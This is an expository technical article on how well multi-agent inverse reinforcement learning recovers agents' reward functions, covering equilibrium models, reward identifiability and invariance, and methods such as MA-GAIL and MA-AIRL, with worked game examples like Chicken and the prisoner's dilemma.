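# How well inverse reinforcement learning recovers reward functions in high-dimensional multi-agent settings, and how recovery is measured

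## What is being recovered, and how a recovery test is set up

In reinforcement learning, an agent, usually a program, learns by trial and error which actions to take. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy, written π(a | s), is the probability of each action a in each state s. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.95, a reward twenty steps away counts for about 36% as much as the same reward now. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

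Inverse reinforcement learning takes agents' observed behaviour and looks for an unknown reward function that accounts for it. Anyone who only wants to copy the behaviour can train a policy to imitate it directly. The reasons Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) give for recovering the reward instead, in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, include inferring what agents intend and retraining them in a new environment.

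With several agents, explaining one agent's behaviour involves the others. Suppose two drivers approach a crossing, and one swerves to give way while the other goes straight. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) gives this game, known as Chicken, the following rewards. If only one driver swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets +1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if neither does, they crash and each gets −10. Someone who watches only this crossing could attribute the swerve to fear of a crash or to courtesy. Both explanations fit what happened, but they predict different behaviour at the next crossing if the oncoming driver there is timid.

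### From optimal behaviour to equilibrium

The usual model is the Markov game. It has N agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a distribution of starting states, a discount factor, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N), and a reward function r_i(s, a₁, …, a_N) for each agent i. The next state and each agent's reward can depend on all the agents' actions.

With a single agent, analysts commonly assume that the expert's policy is optimal. In a Markov game, however, an agent's optimal policy depends on the other agents' policies. In the game of chicken, for example, going straight is better than swerving if the other driver swerves (+1 instead of 0), but much worse if the other driver goes straight (−10 instead of −1). The assumption therefore has to be about the joint policy, and game theory offers several kinds of equilibrium to choose from.

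In a Nash equilibrium no agent can raise its expected return by changing its own policy alone. Writing V_i for agent i's expected return and −i for all the other agents, the condition is

$$V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \ge V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every alternative policy } \pi_i'.$$

An agent's regret is the most it could gain by switching to its best policy while the others keep theirs. At a Nash equilibrium, every agent's regret is zero. Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver always goes straight and the other always swerves. In the third, each driver independently goes straight with probability 1/10.

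In a Nash equilibrium, agents choose their actions independently. A correlated equilibrium drops this requirement and lets a shared signal coordinate them. For example, a traffic light can favour each driver half the time, and neither gains by disobeying it while the other obeys. Each driver then has an average payoff of 0, compared with −0.1 when both randomise independently.

Neither concept leaves room for mistakes, and Yu and colleagues object to both on that ground, since real experts make them. The common remedy comes from McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In the logit version of their equilibrium, agents choose better actions more often, though not always:

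$$\pi_i(a_i \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\lambda\, Q_i(s,a_i)\big)}{\sum_{a_i'} \exp\big(\lambda\, Q_i(s,a_i')\big)}$$

Here Q_i(s, a_i) is the return agent i expects from taking action a_i in state s, averaged over the other agents' actions. The rationality parameter λ sets how sharply the agent responds to differences in return. At λ = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as λ grows the agent gets closer to always taking its best action. Because Q_i depends on the other agents' policies, which obey the same formula, the equilibrium is a fixed point. If both drivers in Chicken behave alike, each goes straight with probability 0.5 at λ = 0, about 0.22 at λ = 1 and about 0.12 at λ = 10, approaching the Nash value of 0.1 as λ grows further.

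This noise is useful for the inverse problem. The logarithm of the ratio between two action probabilities equals λ times the difference in their expected returns, so the frequencies in the data measure how much better one action is than another, whereas a Nash equilibrium would show only that the chosen action is no worse. But the data determine only the product of λ and the reward, so doubling every reward and halving λ leaves the behaviour unchanged. Yu and colleagues set λ to 1 for convenience. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) infers λ along with the reward, which can work only if some other restriction fixes the reward's scale. Papers also define λ differently. In Freihaut and Ramponi's *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), λ is the weight on randomness, so a large value means a less rational agent.

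Freihaut and Ramponi add that the noise leaves a single equilibrium, so the analyst need not guess which of several the experts had settled on, but this is true only if there is enough noise. In Chicken at λ = 1, the formula above has a second kind of solution, in which one driver goes straight about 73% of the time and the other about 0.2%. The symmetric solution is unique only when λ is below roughly 0.5. Yu and colleagues assume that the experts' equilibrium is unique in a variant where agents take turns responding to one another's latest actions.

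### The problem that one agent faces

Nash and logit equilibria both allow a simplification. Hold the policies of all agents except i fixed, and agent i faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Fu and colleagues define this induced problem by averaging the transitions and the reward over the other agents' actions:

$$P^{\pi_{-i}}(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_1,\dots,a_N) \prod_{j \ne i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

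$$r_i^{\pi_{-i}}(s, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}}\big[\, r_i(s, a_1,\dots,a_N) \,\big]$$

A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each agent's policy is optimal in the single-agent problem it faces with the other agents' policies held fixed. An analyst can therefore run a separate single-agent inference for each agent, without solving for an equilibrium.

The averaging loses information. If the oncoming driver always goes straight, the other driver's induced reward is −1 for swerving and −10 for going straight. The two reward entries for when the oncoming driver swerves have zero weight, so no amount of data from this equilibrium can reveal them. Under a logit equilibrium every entry has some weight, but Freihaut and Ramponi show that the demonstrations still determine only the average, because an agent's policy has one probability for each of its own actions while its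 reward has one unknown for each joint action. With two agents and five actions each, an agent's policy provides four independent frequencies per state, while its reward has 25 unknowns. Further assumptions can sometimes make the reward identifiable, as Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* for two-player zero-sum games under linear assumptions.

In practice, the analyst also has to estimate the other agents' policies from the same demonstrations. If each estimate is off by at most c in total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event), Fu and colleagues bound the extra error in return by 2·r_max·N·c/(1 − γ)², where r_max is the largest reward. For N = 3 agents, γ = 0.95 and c = 0.02, the bound is 48·r_max. An agent that earned the maximum reward at every step would have a discounted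 return of only 20·r_max, so the bound guarantees nothing at these fairly ordinary settings.

### The maximum entropy principle

Many reward functions fit any set of demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, the expert's included. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008 for single agents, deals with this by choosing the most random distribution over trajectories that still earns the expert's expected reward. (A trajectory τ is a whole sequence of states and actions.) For a reward function with parameters ω, the distribution is

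$$p_\omega(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z_\omega}\, \eta(s_1) \prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \exp\Big(\sum_t r_\omega(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

where η is the distribution of starting states. Of two trajectories that the dynamics make equally likely, the one with one more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as probable. The method then picks the ω under which the demonstrations are most likely, which means maximising their average total reward minus log Z_ω. The zero reward now does badly, because it predicts random behaviour.

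The normalising sum Z_ω is hard to compute because it runs over every possible trajectory. Three agents with five moves each have 125 joint actions per step and about 10^105 joint action sequences over fifty steps. Dynamic programming avoids enumerating them when the states fit in a table and the analyst knows the transition probabilities. If the states are continuous, the sum becomes an integral, and if the dynamics are unknown, the analyst can't write down its terms. Methods for large problems estimate Z_ω from sampled behaviour, mostly through adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell the experts' behaviour from the learner's.

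### The standard test

Whether any of this recovers the reward is an empirical matter, and the usual experiment has five steps.

1. The experimenter fixes a true reward for each agent, normally the one that comes with a simulated environment.
2. Expert agents train on that reward. Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*, give them 50,000 episodes on small tasks and 100,000 on large ones.
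3. The experts act, and the experimenter records states and joint actions without the rewards. Yu and colleagues record 200 episodes of 50 steps; Jeon and colleagues record 50, 100 or 200 episodes of 25 steps.
4. The inverse method receives these demonstrations, in most cases along with the simulator for its own trial runs, and outputs one recovered reward per agent.
5. The experimenter compares the result with the true reward. Yu and colleagues correlate the two. Jeon and colleagues train new agents on the recovered reward and score them on the true one.

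The second and third steps deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. Every method assumes that the experts are in some equilibrium, but training does not guarantee this. Fu and colleagues checked their experts and found a maximum regret of 0.011, compared with 41.3 for random policies. Jeon and colleagues had their experts always take the most probable action while recording. This makes the experts look far more rational than they were after training, and it removes the action frequencies from which differences in return could be estimated with a logit model.

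The first step is possible only where the experimenter controls the reward. *MA-UITD* (2026) works from recorded data with no further access to the environment, so it aims only for a representative reward for each agent and does not claim to recover the unique true one.

### The particle environments

Yu et al., Fu et al. and Jeon et al. all test in the particle environments, a set of simulated tasks. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) used these tasks to train cooperating and competing agents. Agents move among landmarks in a two-dimensional plane, with continuous positions and discrete time steps. Each agent acts on its own observation, which may omit part of the state.

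In cooperative navigation, also called Simple Spread, three agents have to cover three landmarks. They share a reward that rises as some agent gets closer to each landmark, and they receive a penalty for collisions.

The cooperative communication task has a speaker and a listener. The speaker sees the colour of the target landmark but cannot move. The listener can move and sees all three landmarks, without knowing which is the target. At each step the speaker sends a message, which is a vector of three numbers in the version that *Cooperative and Competitive Biases for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes. The reward depends on the listener's distance from the target.

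In keep-away, an agent heads for a target landmark while an adversary tries to push it away. Simple Push is a close variant. The adversary's reward differs from paper to paper. Lowe and colleagues reward it for its own closeness to the target, which it has to guess from the agent's movements. In *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning* (2023), its reward is also higher when the agent is far from the landmark. Fu and colleagues penalise the adversary when the agent is close to the landmark, and add a small term for the adversary's own position. They always put the landmark at the origin, so the adversary doesn't have to guess where it is. Keep-away scores from different papers may therefore measure recovery of different true rewards.

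Rover Tower is the large task. Jeon and colleagues run it with 8, 12 and 16 agents, half of them rovers and half towers, paired at random. Each tower cannot move but knows its rover's destination, and has to guide the rover there by sending messages.

Yu and colleagues use "high-dimensional" to describe the continuous observations in their setting, which never has more than three agents. Positions and velocities for three agents plus positions for three landmarks make 18 numbers. A table with ten bins per number would need 10^18 cells, which rules out the older methods built on tables and linear programming, so neural networks have to represent the policies and rewards. But 18 inputs are few for a neural network, so success at that size is weak evidence about what happens with many agents.

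### Three questions for a judge

Recovering the reward can mean at least three things: that the learned reward has the right values, that it produces the right behaviour in the same game with the same partners, or that it produces the right behaviour with new partners or in changed surroundings.

A recovered reward can have the wrong values and still produce the right behaviour in the setting it was learned from. Jeon and colleagues found that new agents trained on recovered rewards could reach expert behaviour even when those rewards correlated poorly with the true ones. A recovered reward can also reproduce the observed behaviour but fail when the other agents act differently. If the reward recovered from the driver who swerved is 1 for swerving and 0 for going straight, whatever the other driver does, it reproduces the observed crossing perfectly. But when the other driver yields, it still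 favours swerving, while the true reward favours going straight. Fu and colleagues' reduction to single-agent problems always yields rewards of this kind, which cannot depend on the other agents' actions.

A recovered reward can also be nearly correct and still produce the wrong behaviour. Suppose a method recovers a driver's rewards in Chicken exactly, except that it swaps the two rewards for facing a yielding opponent, 0 for swerving and +1 for going straight. The Pearson correlation with the true reward across the four outcomes is still 0.99, where 1 means that the two sets of values lie on a rising straight line. Yet a driver trained on the recovered reward would never choose to go straight. Most of the correlation comes from the −10 for a crash, but the choice against a yielding opponent depends only on the two swapped rewards.

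## When two reward functions count as the same

In the Chicken example, a recovered reward correlated at 0.99 with the true one but still produced the wrong driving behaviour. Two reward functions can also differ at every step and lead to exactly the same behaviour, so an evaluator who counts every numerical difference as an error will reject good recoveries. The evaluator first has to decide which differences matter, and that depends on the reward's intended use.

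*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines when two reward functions count as the same for single agents. Two reward functions are equivalent under a data source if they would produce the same data, in which case even unlimited data cannot separate them. They are equivalent for a given use if they lead to the same result in that use. The data are good enough for the use if any two rewards that the data cannot separate also lead to the same result. Predicting how the same two drivers will behave at the same crossing tolerates much more ambiguity in the reward than predicting how one of them will treat a stranger.

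### Scaling, constants and potential shaping

Multiplying an agent's reward by a positive number multiplies all its returns by that number, so the ranking of its policies doesn't change. The number can differ between agents. But under a logit equilibrium, behaviour stays the same only if λ is divided by the same number.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step adds the same total to every policy's return when all episodes have the same length. If the agents can end an episode early, adding 1 per step gives them a reason to keep it going.

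Potential shaping is less obvious. Take any function φ of the state, called the potential, and add γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that this leaves a single agent's optimal policy unchanged. In cooperative navigation, φ could be minus an agent's distance from the nearest landmark. The agent then earns extra for moving closer and pays for moving away. Over an episode of T steps, almost all of this cancels:

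$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, at the same discount, so the two terms cancel. If the game never ends and φ is bounded, the term for the last state vanishes, and the return changes by −φ(s₀) whatever the agents do.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, used this cancellation to extend the result to games. Shaping lowers both sides of agent i's Nash inequality by φ(s₀), so the set of Nash equilibria stays the same, even if each agent has a different potential. Logit equilibria also stay the same, because shaping shifts the expected returns of all actions in a state by the same amount. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under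 Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved conversely that any added term that depends on the current and next state but does not have the shaping form can change the equilibria of some game.

In games that end, φ has to be zero in the final state. The particle tasks stop after 25 or 50 steps, wherever the agents are. At γ = 0.95, discounting leaves 28% of the last state's potential after 25 steps and 8% after 50. If the agents train on these truncated returns, a large potential can still influence where they try to finish.

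Two reward functions with the same equilibria can still lead learners to different ones. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game where the first agent's opening move leads either to a safe reward of 9 or to a state where the agents get 10 if they pick the same action and −10 if they don't. Without shaping, the learners settled on the best equilibrium in 72% of runs. They did so in every run when the shaping potentials rose towards successful coordination, but always took the safe reward when the potentials rose towards failed coordination. An evaluation that retrains agents on each reward function can therefore score two equivalent ones differently.

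### Adding a function of the other agents' actions

Games allow one more change, which has no single-agent counterpart. In a one-shot game, add to agent i's reward any function h of the other agents' actions. The advantage of action a_i over action a_i′ is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_i(a_i,a_{-i}) + h(a_{-i})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r_i(a_i',a_{-i}) + h(a_{-i})\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r_i(a_i,a_{-i})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big]$$

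The other agents choose without seeing agent i's action, so h has the same expected value whichever action agent i takes, and it cancels when those actions are compared. Agent i's choices therefore stay the same with any set of partners.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. The table gives one player's reward in three games: the prisoner's dilemma, a version that subtracts 3 from that reward whenever the partner cooperates, and a common-interest game where both players always get the same reward.

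| Own action, partner's action | Prisoner's dilemma | Minus 3 if the partner cooperates | Common-interest game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first two columns, defecting always gives exactly 1 more reward than cooperating, so nobody can distinguish the two reward functions from records of one-shot play. Yet a player with the first reward function would much prefer a cooperative partner, while a player with the second wouldn't care.

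*Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) shows that transformations acting player by player and strategy by strategy preserve best responses in every game only if they are positive affine, meaning that they multiply payoffs by a positive number and add a term. Keeping the payoffs in the same order is not enough. If the payoff for a crash in Chicken changes from −10 to −2, the four outcomes keep their order, but going straight is now the best response when the other driver goes straight less than half the time, up from a tenth.

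For the special case of deterministic games, Abboud and Gal (2026) prove in *ARMS* that two rewards give an agent the same best responses to fixed partners if they rank all trajectories alike. The partners also must not randomise, because the proof treats the problem the agent faces as deterministic.

The invariance to h can fail when the game has more than one step, because agent i's actions may influence what the others do later. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma has two rounds. The partner cooperates in the first round and copies the player's first move in the second. Whatever the partner does, the player does best to defect in the second round. With γ = 0.95 and the original reward, cooperating first earns 3 + 0.95 × 4 = 6.8, while defecting first earns 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 4.95, so the player should cooperate first. With the reward from the second column, cooperating first earns 0.95 and defecting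 first earns 1.95, so the player should defect first. The player's first move determines whether the partner cooperates in the second round, and subtracting 3 when the partner cooperates removes the benefit of securing that cooperation.

The added term still does not change agent i's behaviour when agent i has no such influence. In cooperative communication, if the speaker sees only the target's colour, the listener cannot affect later messages, so any function of those messages can be added to the listener's reward without changing its behaviour. But the speaker's messages affect the listener's movements, so adding a term for those movements to the speaker's reward would change what the speaker should send.

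### The feasible reward set

Suppose an analyst sees two players who always defect. Joint defection is an equilibrium of both the prisoner's dilemma and the common-interest game, since in each a player who cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1. The observation therefore fits a conflict and a shared goal equally well. Anyone who wants to help the players needs to know which game they are in, because enforcing cooperation would raise both players' rewards from 1 to 3 in the prisoner's dilemma but lower them from 1 to 0 in the common-interest game.

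Freihaut and Ramponi study the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the observed joint policy is a Nash equilibrium, whatever the starting state. For joint defection, the only condition on each player's reward function is that defecting against a defector must give at least as much reward as cooperating against one. The two rewards for facing a cooperator can be anything.

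If nobody randomises at the equilibrium, the general solution has a simple form. For joint actions in which the others play their equilibrium actions, written a*₋ᵢ,

$$r_i(s, a_i, a^*_{-i}) = V_i(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V_i(s')\big] - A_i(s, a_i), \qquad A_i \ge 0,$$

where A_i is zero for the action that agent i was seen to take. The V terms are potential shaping with φ = −V_i, so they are free. A_i is a penalty for each action not taken, and it can have any size. The rewards for all other joint actions are free as well. With two agents and five actions each, that leaves 20 of an agent's 25 rewards per state with no constraint at all. With three agents it leaves 120 of 125.

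This freedom allows equilibria that the true game doesn't have. In the common-interest game, joint cooperation is also an equilibrium, because a player who defects alone still gets 0. Agents trained on that reward could settle on cooperating, although in the prisoner's dilemma each of them would gain 1 by defecting. Freihaut and Ramponi prove that the loss can be much larger in a Markov game by constructing one in which agents trained on a feasible, non-constant reward have regret of order 1/(1 − γ), the same order as the largest returns in such games.

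They also propose a narrower definition, which requires the reward to support every equilibrium of the true game. This is hard to apply, since computing even one equilibrium is intractable in general. It would not help here either, because it allows rewards that add new equilibria. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, joint defection, and the common-interest game supports it, so that game meets the narrower definition too.

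### What noisy play adds

Freihaut and Ramponi's main remedy is entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for randomness to each agent's return. In a one-shot game, this gives exactly the logit equilibrium. With λ as the rationality parameter, the agent's average reward then satisfies

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\, r_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \pi_i(a_i \mid s) + V_i(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_i(s')\big]$$

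The unknown penalty is now −(1/λ) log π_i(a_i | s), which an analyst can estimate by counting how often the agent takes each action. At λ = 1, an action taken 5% of the time has a penalty of about 3. The inequalities are now equations, and only the shaping terms and the way the average is split among the other agents' actions remain undetermined. Skalse and colleagues similarly find that, for single agents, an optimal policy is consistent with a very wide class of rewards, while a noisily rational one determines the reward up to potential shaping and shifts of reward between possible next states that keep the average the same.

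In the example, noise in the players' choices makes the two games distinguishable. At λ = 1, players defect 73.1% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and 65.9% of the time in the common-interest game, where defecting is better only if the partner also defects. About 160 observed choices would put these rates two standard errors apart. As players become more rational, their behaviour reveals less about their rewards. At λ = 5, the rates are 99.33% and 99.31%, and separating them by two standard errors would take about half a million choices.

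Even at λ = 1, noisy play rules out this prisoner's dilemma but not a version with its rewards multiplied by 0.659, in which players also defect 65.9% of the time. The defection rate determines only the average advantage of defecting, not the separate advantages against a defector and against a cooperator.

For the same reason, a recovered reward can have equilibria that the original game lacks. In Freihaut and Ramponi's simulations of simple games, rewards recovered from noisy play introduced no new pure equilibria (those in which nobody randomises), but this is not guaranteed in general. A counterexample is a game in which defecting is better by 2 against a defector and worse by 1.72 against a cooperator. At a defection rate of 73.1%, the average advantage of defecting is 1, as in the original prisoner's dilemma, so the noisy play is the same. But in this game joint cooperation is a strict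 equilibrium. Whether a method returns such a reward depends on how it chooses among the candidates that fit.

These differences show up when an agent's partner changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that when reward can be shifted between possible next states, the learned reward can be arbitrary wherever the transition probabilities change. In a game, these probabilities depend on the partner's actions, so a new partner changes them. Observing an agent in several groups therefore gives equations for its reward that observing it in one group cannot.

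The alternative is to assume more about the reward. Freihaut and Ramponi show that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if it is the sum of one term for the agent's own action and one for the other agent's, and if the analyst sees sufficiently varied conditions. The prisoner's dilemma has this form, with a reward of 3 if the partner cooperates plus 1 for defecting. The common-interest game does not, so this assumption rules it out regardless of the data. The zero-sum assumption that Liao and colleagues use would rule out both games.

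### The zero reward and imperfect experts

Models of noisy play rule out the zero reward. Under exact equilibrium, however, the zero reward is consistent with any behaviour, so methods that assume exact equilibrium need another rule to exclude it.

One option is to make the Nash inequality strict, as Freihaut and Ramponi did in an earlier version of their paper. This excludes the zero reward, but also every equilibrium in which agents randomise, because an agent randomises only between actions that are equally good for it. Freihaut and Ramponi also suggest looking for a reward under which the observed equilibrium is the only one, but this method could never recover the rewards of Chicken, which has three equilibria.

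Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that, for single agents, fixing the scale of the reward doesn't solve the problem either. They require the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all states and actions. This excludes a reward of zero everywhere, but a constant reward still fits any behaviour. They therefore choose the feasible reward that maximises the gap between the demonstrators' average return and that of a baseline policy known to be worse. A constant reward gives both the same return, so they won't choose it if any feasible reward favours the demonstrators. They can also add a penalty that makes actions nobody took strictly worse.

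The same paper drops the assumption that experts are optimal. The analyst sets a limit on how far each demonstrator might fall short of the best possible return, and a reward is feasible if every demonstrator is within its limit. In the main test, 20 demonstrators moved around a grid with 20 portals, and each knew how to use only one portal. Under the recovered reward, the truly optimal policy fell short of the best return by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with all 20. A maximum entropy method barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it fitted the demonstrators' mistakes along with their skills. The guarantee depends on the limits being large enough, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these limits may be unknown in practice.

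In a game, the matching condition would limit each agent's regret. If the two defectors might each be up to 0.1 short of their best response, cooperating against a defector could yield up to 0.1 more than defecting, so the feasible set gets wider. The gain in the grid came from combining many demonstrators who faced the same problem, but in a game, replacing one demonstrator changes the problem its partners face. The analyst therefore has to record who played with whom and write separate constraints for each group.

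## Learning an explicit reward from high-dimensional demonstrations

The same demonstrations are consistent with many reward functions, so a method that outputs one per agent has to select among them. Four methods do this with neural networks and without knowing the transition probabilities: MA-GAIL (2018), MA-AIRL (2019), MAMQL (2025) and MA-UITD (October 2026). To choose among these methods, an analyst needs to know what each one assumes about the experts, whether it needs a simulator, and which of its outputs is the reward.

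### Imitation with a discriminator

MA-GAIL comes from Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, who extended a single-agent method by Ho and Ermon. Each agent has a policy network and a discriminator. The discriminator outputs D_i(s, a_i), the estimated probability that an action in a given state came from the expert and not from the learner. The two networks train against each other:

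$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\ \sum_i \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log D_i(s,a_i)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log(1-D_i(s,a_i))\big] \Big)$$

Here π_E is the experts' joint policy and π is the learners'. (Song and colleagues swap the two labels, which makes no substantive difference.) The learners act in a simulator that must supply states but not rewards.

The derivation assumes that the experts play a Nash equilibrium in which each expert's policy is the only best response to the others. The mixed equilibrium of Chicken violates this assumption because both actions are best responses. The theory also compares each expert with a learner that plays alongside the other experts. Recordings alone don't allow that comparison, so in practice all the learners play together.

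An analyst who knows how the agents' rewards are related can build that knowledge into the method. If the agents have the same reward, they can share one discriminator. If two agents have opposite rewards, a zero-sum version pairs expert and learner trajectories. Otherwise, each agent gets its own discriminator.

MA-GAIL imitates well. In cooperative navigation with 400 demonstration episodes, the experts had an average return of −13.5. MA-GAIL agents with separate discriminators averaged −15.6, and agents trained by behaviour cloning, which learns to predict the experts' actions, averaged −25.8. Song and colleagues also had two-legged robots carry a plank over bumpy ground after the experts had demonstrated on flat ground with a heavier plank. The cloned policies failed 39.8% of the time and the MA-GAIL policies 26.2%.

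Song and colleagues list the discriminators as the recovered reward functions, and this is where the method breaks down. For a fixed learner, the best possible discriminator is

$$D_i(s,a_i) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a_i)}{\rho_E(s,a_i)+\rho_\pi(s,a_i)},$$

where ρ_E and ρ_π measure how often the experts and the learners reach state s and take action a_i. Once the learners match the experts, D_i is 0.5 everywhere. As Yu and colleagues point out, no reward can then be read from it. Before that point, the discriminator does vary, but it measures where the learner currently differs from the expert, so its values depend on when training stops.

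### Building the policy into the discriminator

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fixed this problem for single agents. They adapted a discriminator that Finn and colleagues had proposed for whole trajectories:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + q(a\mid s)}$$

The learner's own action probability q(a | s) is known, so training only has to find f. If the learner visits each state as often as the expert does, the best discriminator has f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s). The discriminator still outputs 0.5 everywhere once q matches π_E, but f remains equal to log π_E(a | s).

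Suppose an expert driver goes straight 10% of the time, and the learner's rate changes during training. The ideal outputs would be:

| Learner goes straight | log D in MA-GAIL: straight | log D in MA-GAIL: swerve | f: straight | f: swerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.79 | −0.44 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| 10% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| 5% | −0.41 | −0.72 | −2.30 | −0.11 |

MA-GAIL's signal first favours swerving, then favours neither action, and finally favours going straight because the learner has overshot. The values of f don't change.

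For a maximum entropy expert, log π_E(a | s) equals the advantage of action a, meaning its value minus the value of the state. Training on this advantage reproduces the expert's policy, so the advantage is a valid reward. But Fu, Luo and Levine warn that it may fail when the dynamics change, since it rewards whatever the expert would have done under the old dynamics. In a game, a new partner changes the dynamics, but the driver's f of −2.30 for going straight stays the same even if the new oncoming driver always swerves.

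### An equilibrium with a usable likelihood

To extend this approach to games, Yu and colleagues needed a formula for the probability of a joint action given all the agents' rewards. The logit equilibrium defines that probability only implicitly, as the solution to a set of equations, so they introduced the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium.

In a one-shot game, start from any joint action and let the agents take turns. On its turn, agent i looks at the others' current actions and draws a new one with probability

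$$P_i(a_i \mid a_{-i}) = \frac{\exp\big(\lambda\, r_i(a_i,a_{-i})\big)}{\sum_{a_i'}\exp\big(\lambda\, r_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big)}.$$

If this continues indefinitely, the frequencies of the joint actions converge, and these long-run frequencies are the equilibrium. For a Markov game, the construction starts at the last time step and works backwards. It replaces r_i with Q_i, which is r_i plus expected later rewards and a bonus for the randomness of later actions.

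In Chicken at λ = 1, exactly one driver goes straight in 84% of crossings, both swerve in 16%, and they crash in about 0.005%. They crash more often, in 5% of crossings, in the symmetric logit equilibrium, where they choose independently instead of taking turns, which coordinates them much as a traffic light would.

The agents' formulas don't always fit a single joint distribution. They do in Chicken and whenever all the agents have the same reward, but not in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. When no joint distribution fits exactly, the long-run distribution is only approximately consistent with the formulas. Yu and colleagues appeal to results on similar statistical models, in which the approximation works well when the formulas come from a large dataset.

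### From the joint likelihood to a discriminator

The natural next step would be to choose the rewards that make the recorded joint actions most likely. But the long-run distribution has no closed form, so Yu and colleagues use the pseudolikelihood, which Besag introduced in 1975. It replaces the joint probability with a product of each agent's probability given what the others did:

$$\log \pi(a\mid s)\ \approx\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_i(a_i\mid a_{-i},s)$$

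For three agents with five actions each, this needs only three sums of five terms. In a one-shot game with λ = 1, the contribution of one recorded joint action a is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[r_i(a) - \log\sum_{a_i'}\exp r_i(a_i',a_{-i})\Big].$$

With enough data, the true rewards are a stationary point of this objective, because the predicted conditional frequencies then equal the observed ones. Yu and colleagues prove that, as the number of independent demonstrations grows, the stationarity equations have a root that approaches the maximiser of the joint likelihood. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find that root, because a neural network's objective can have many other roots of this kind.

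If the experts behaved this way, the data would reveal much more about their rewards than data from a logit equilibrium would. In Chicken, the conditional frequencies would show that going straight is better than swerving by 1 against a driver who swerves and worse by 9 against one who goes straight. Only a term that depends on the other driver's action alone would remain undetermined.

In games with many steps, each agent's term again contains a sum over trajectories. Yu and colleagues show that agent i's conditional policy is the best match to a maximum entropy distribution over trajectories that holds the other agents' behaviour fixed. Each agent therefore has its own version of the maximum entropy likelihood, with a normalising sum Z_i.

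They estimate Z_i by importance sampling, which means simulating trajectories with a policy q_i and weighting each one by the exponential of its total reward divided by its probability under q_i. If q_i rarely reaches trajectories with high reward, a few samples get enormous weights and the estimate is noisy. The sampler therefore has to improve along with the reward. The discriminator from the single-agent method does both jobs, with one f_i and one q_i per agent. The policy's training signal is

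$$\log D_i - \log(1-D_i) = f_i - \log q_i,$$

so the policy maximises f_i plus a bonus for randomness, which is exactly the maximum entropy objective.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

MA-AIRL does not report f as the reward. Like Fu, Luo and Levine, Yu and colleagues split it into two networks:

$$f_i(s,a,s') = g_i(s,a) + \gamma h_i(s') - h_i(s)$$

The term h is meant to absorb the potential shaping, leaving the reward in g. For a reward r(s) and deterministic transitions, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), which has the same form as f. Fu, Luo and Levine prove that g then equals the true reward and h the value function, each up to a constant. The proof requires that g and the true reward depend only on the state, and that the transitions connect the states well enough to separate a function of s from a function of s′ when only their sum is known.

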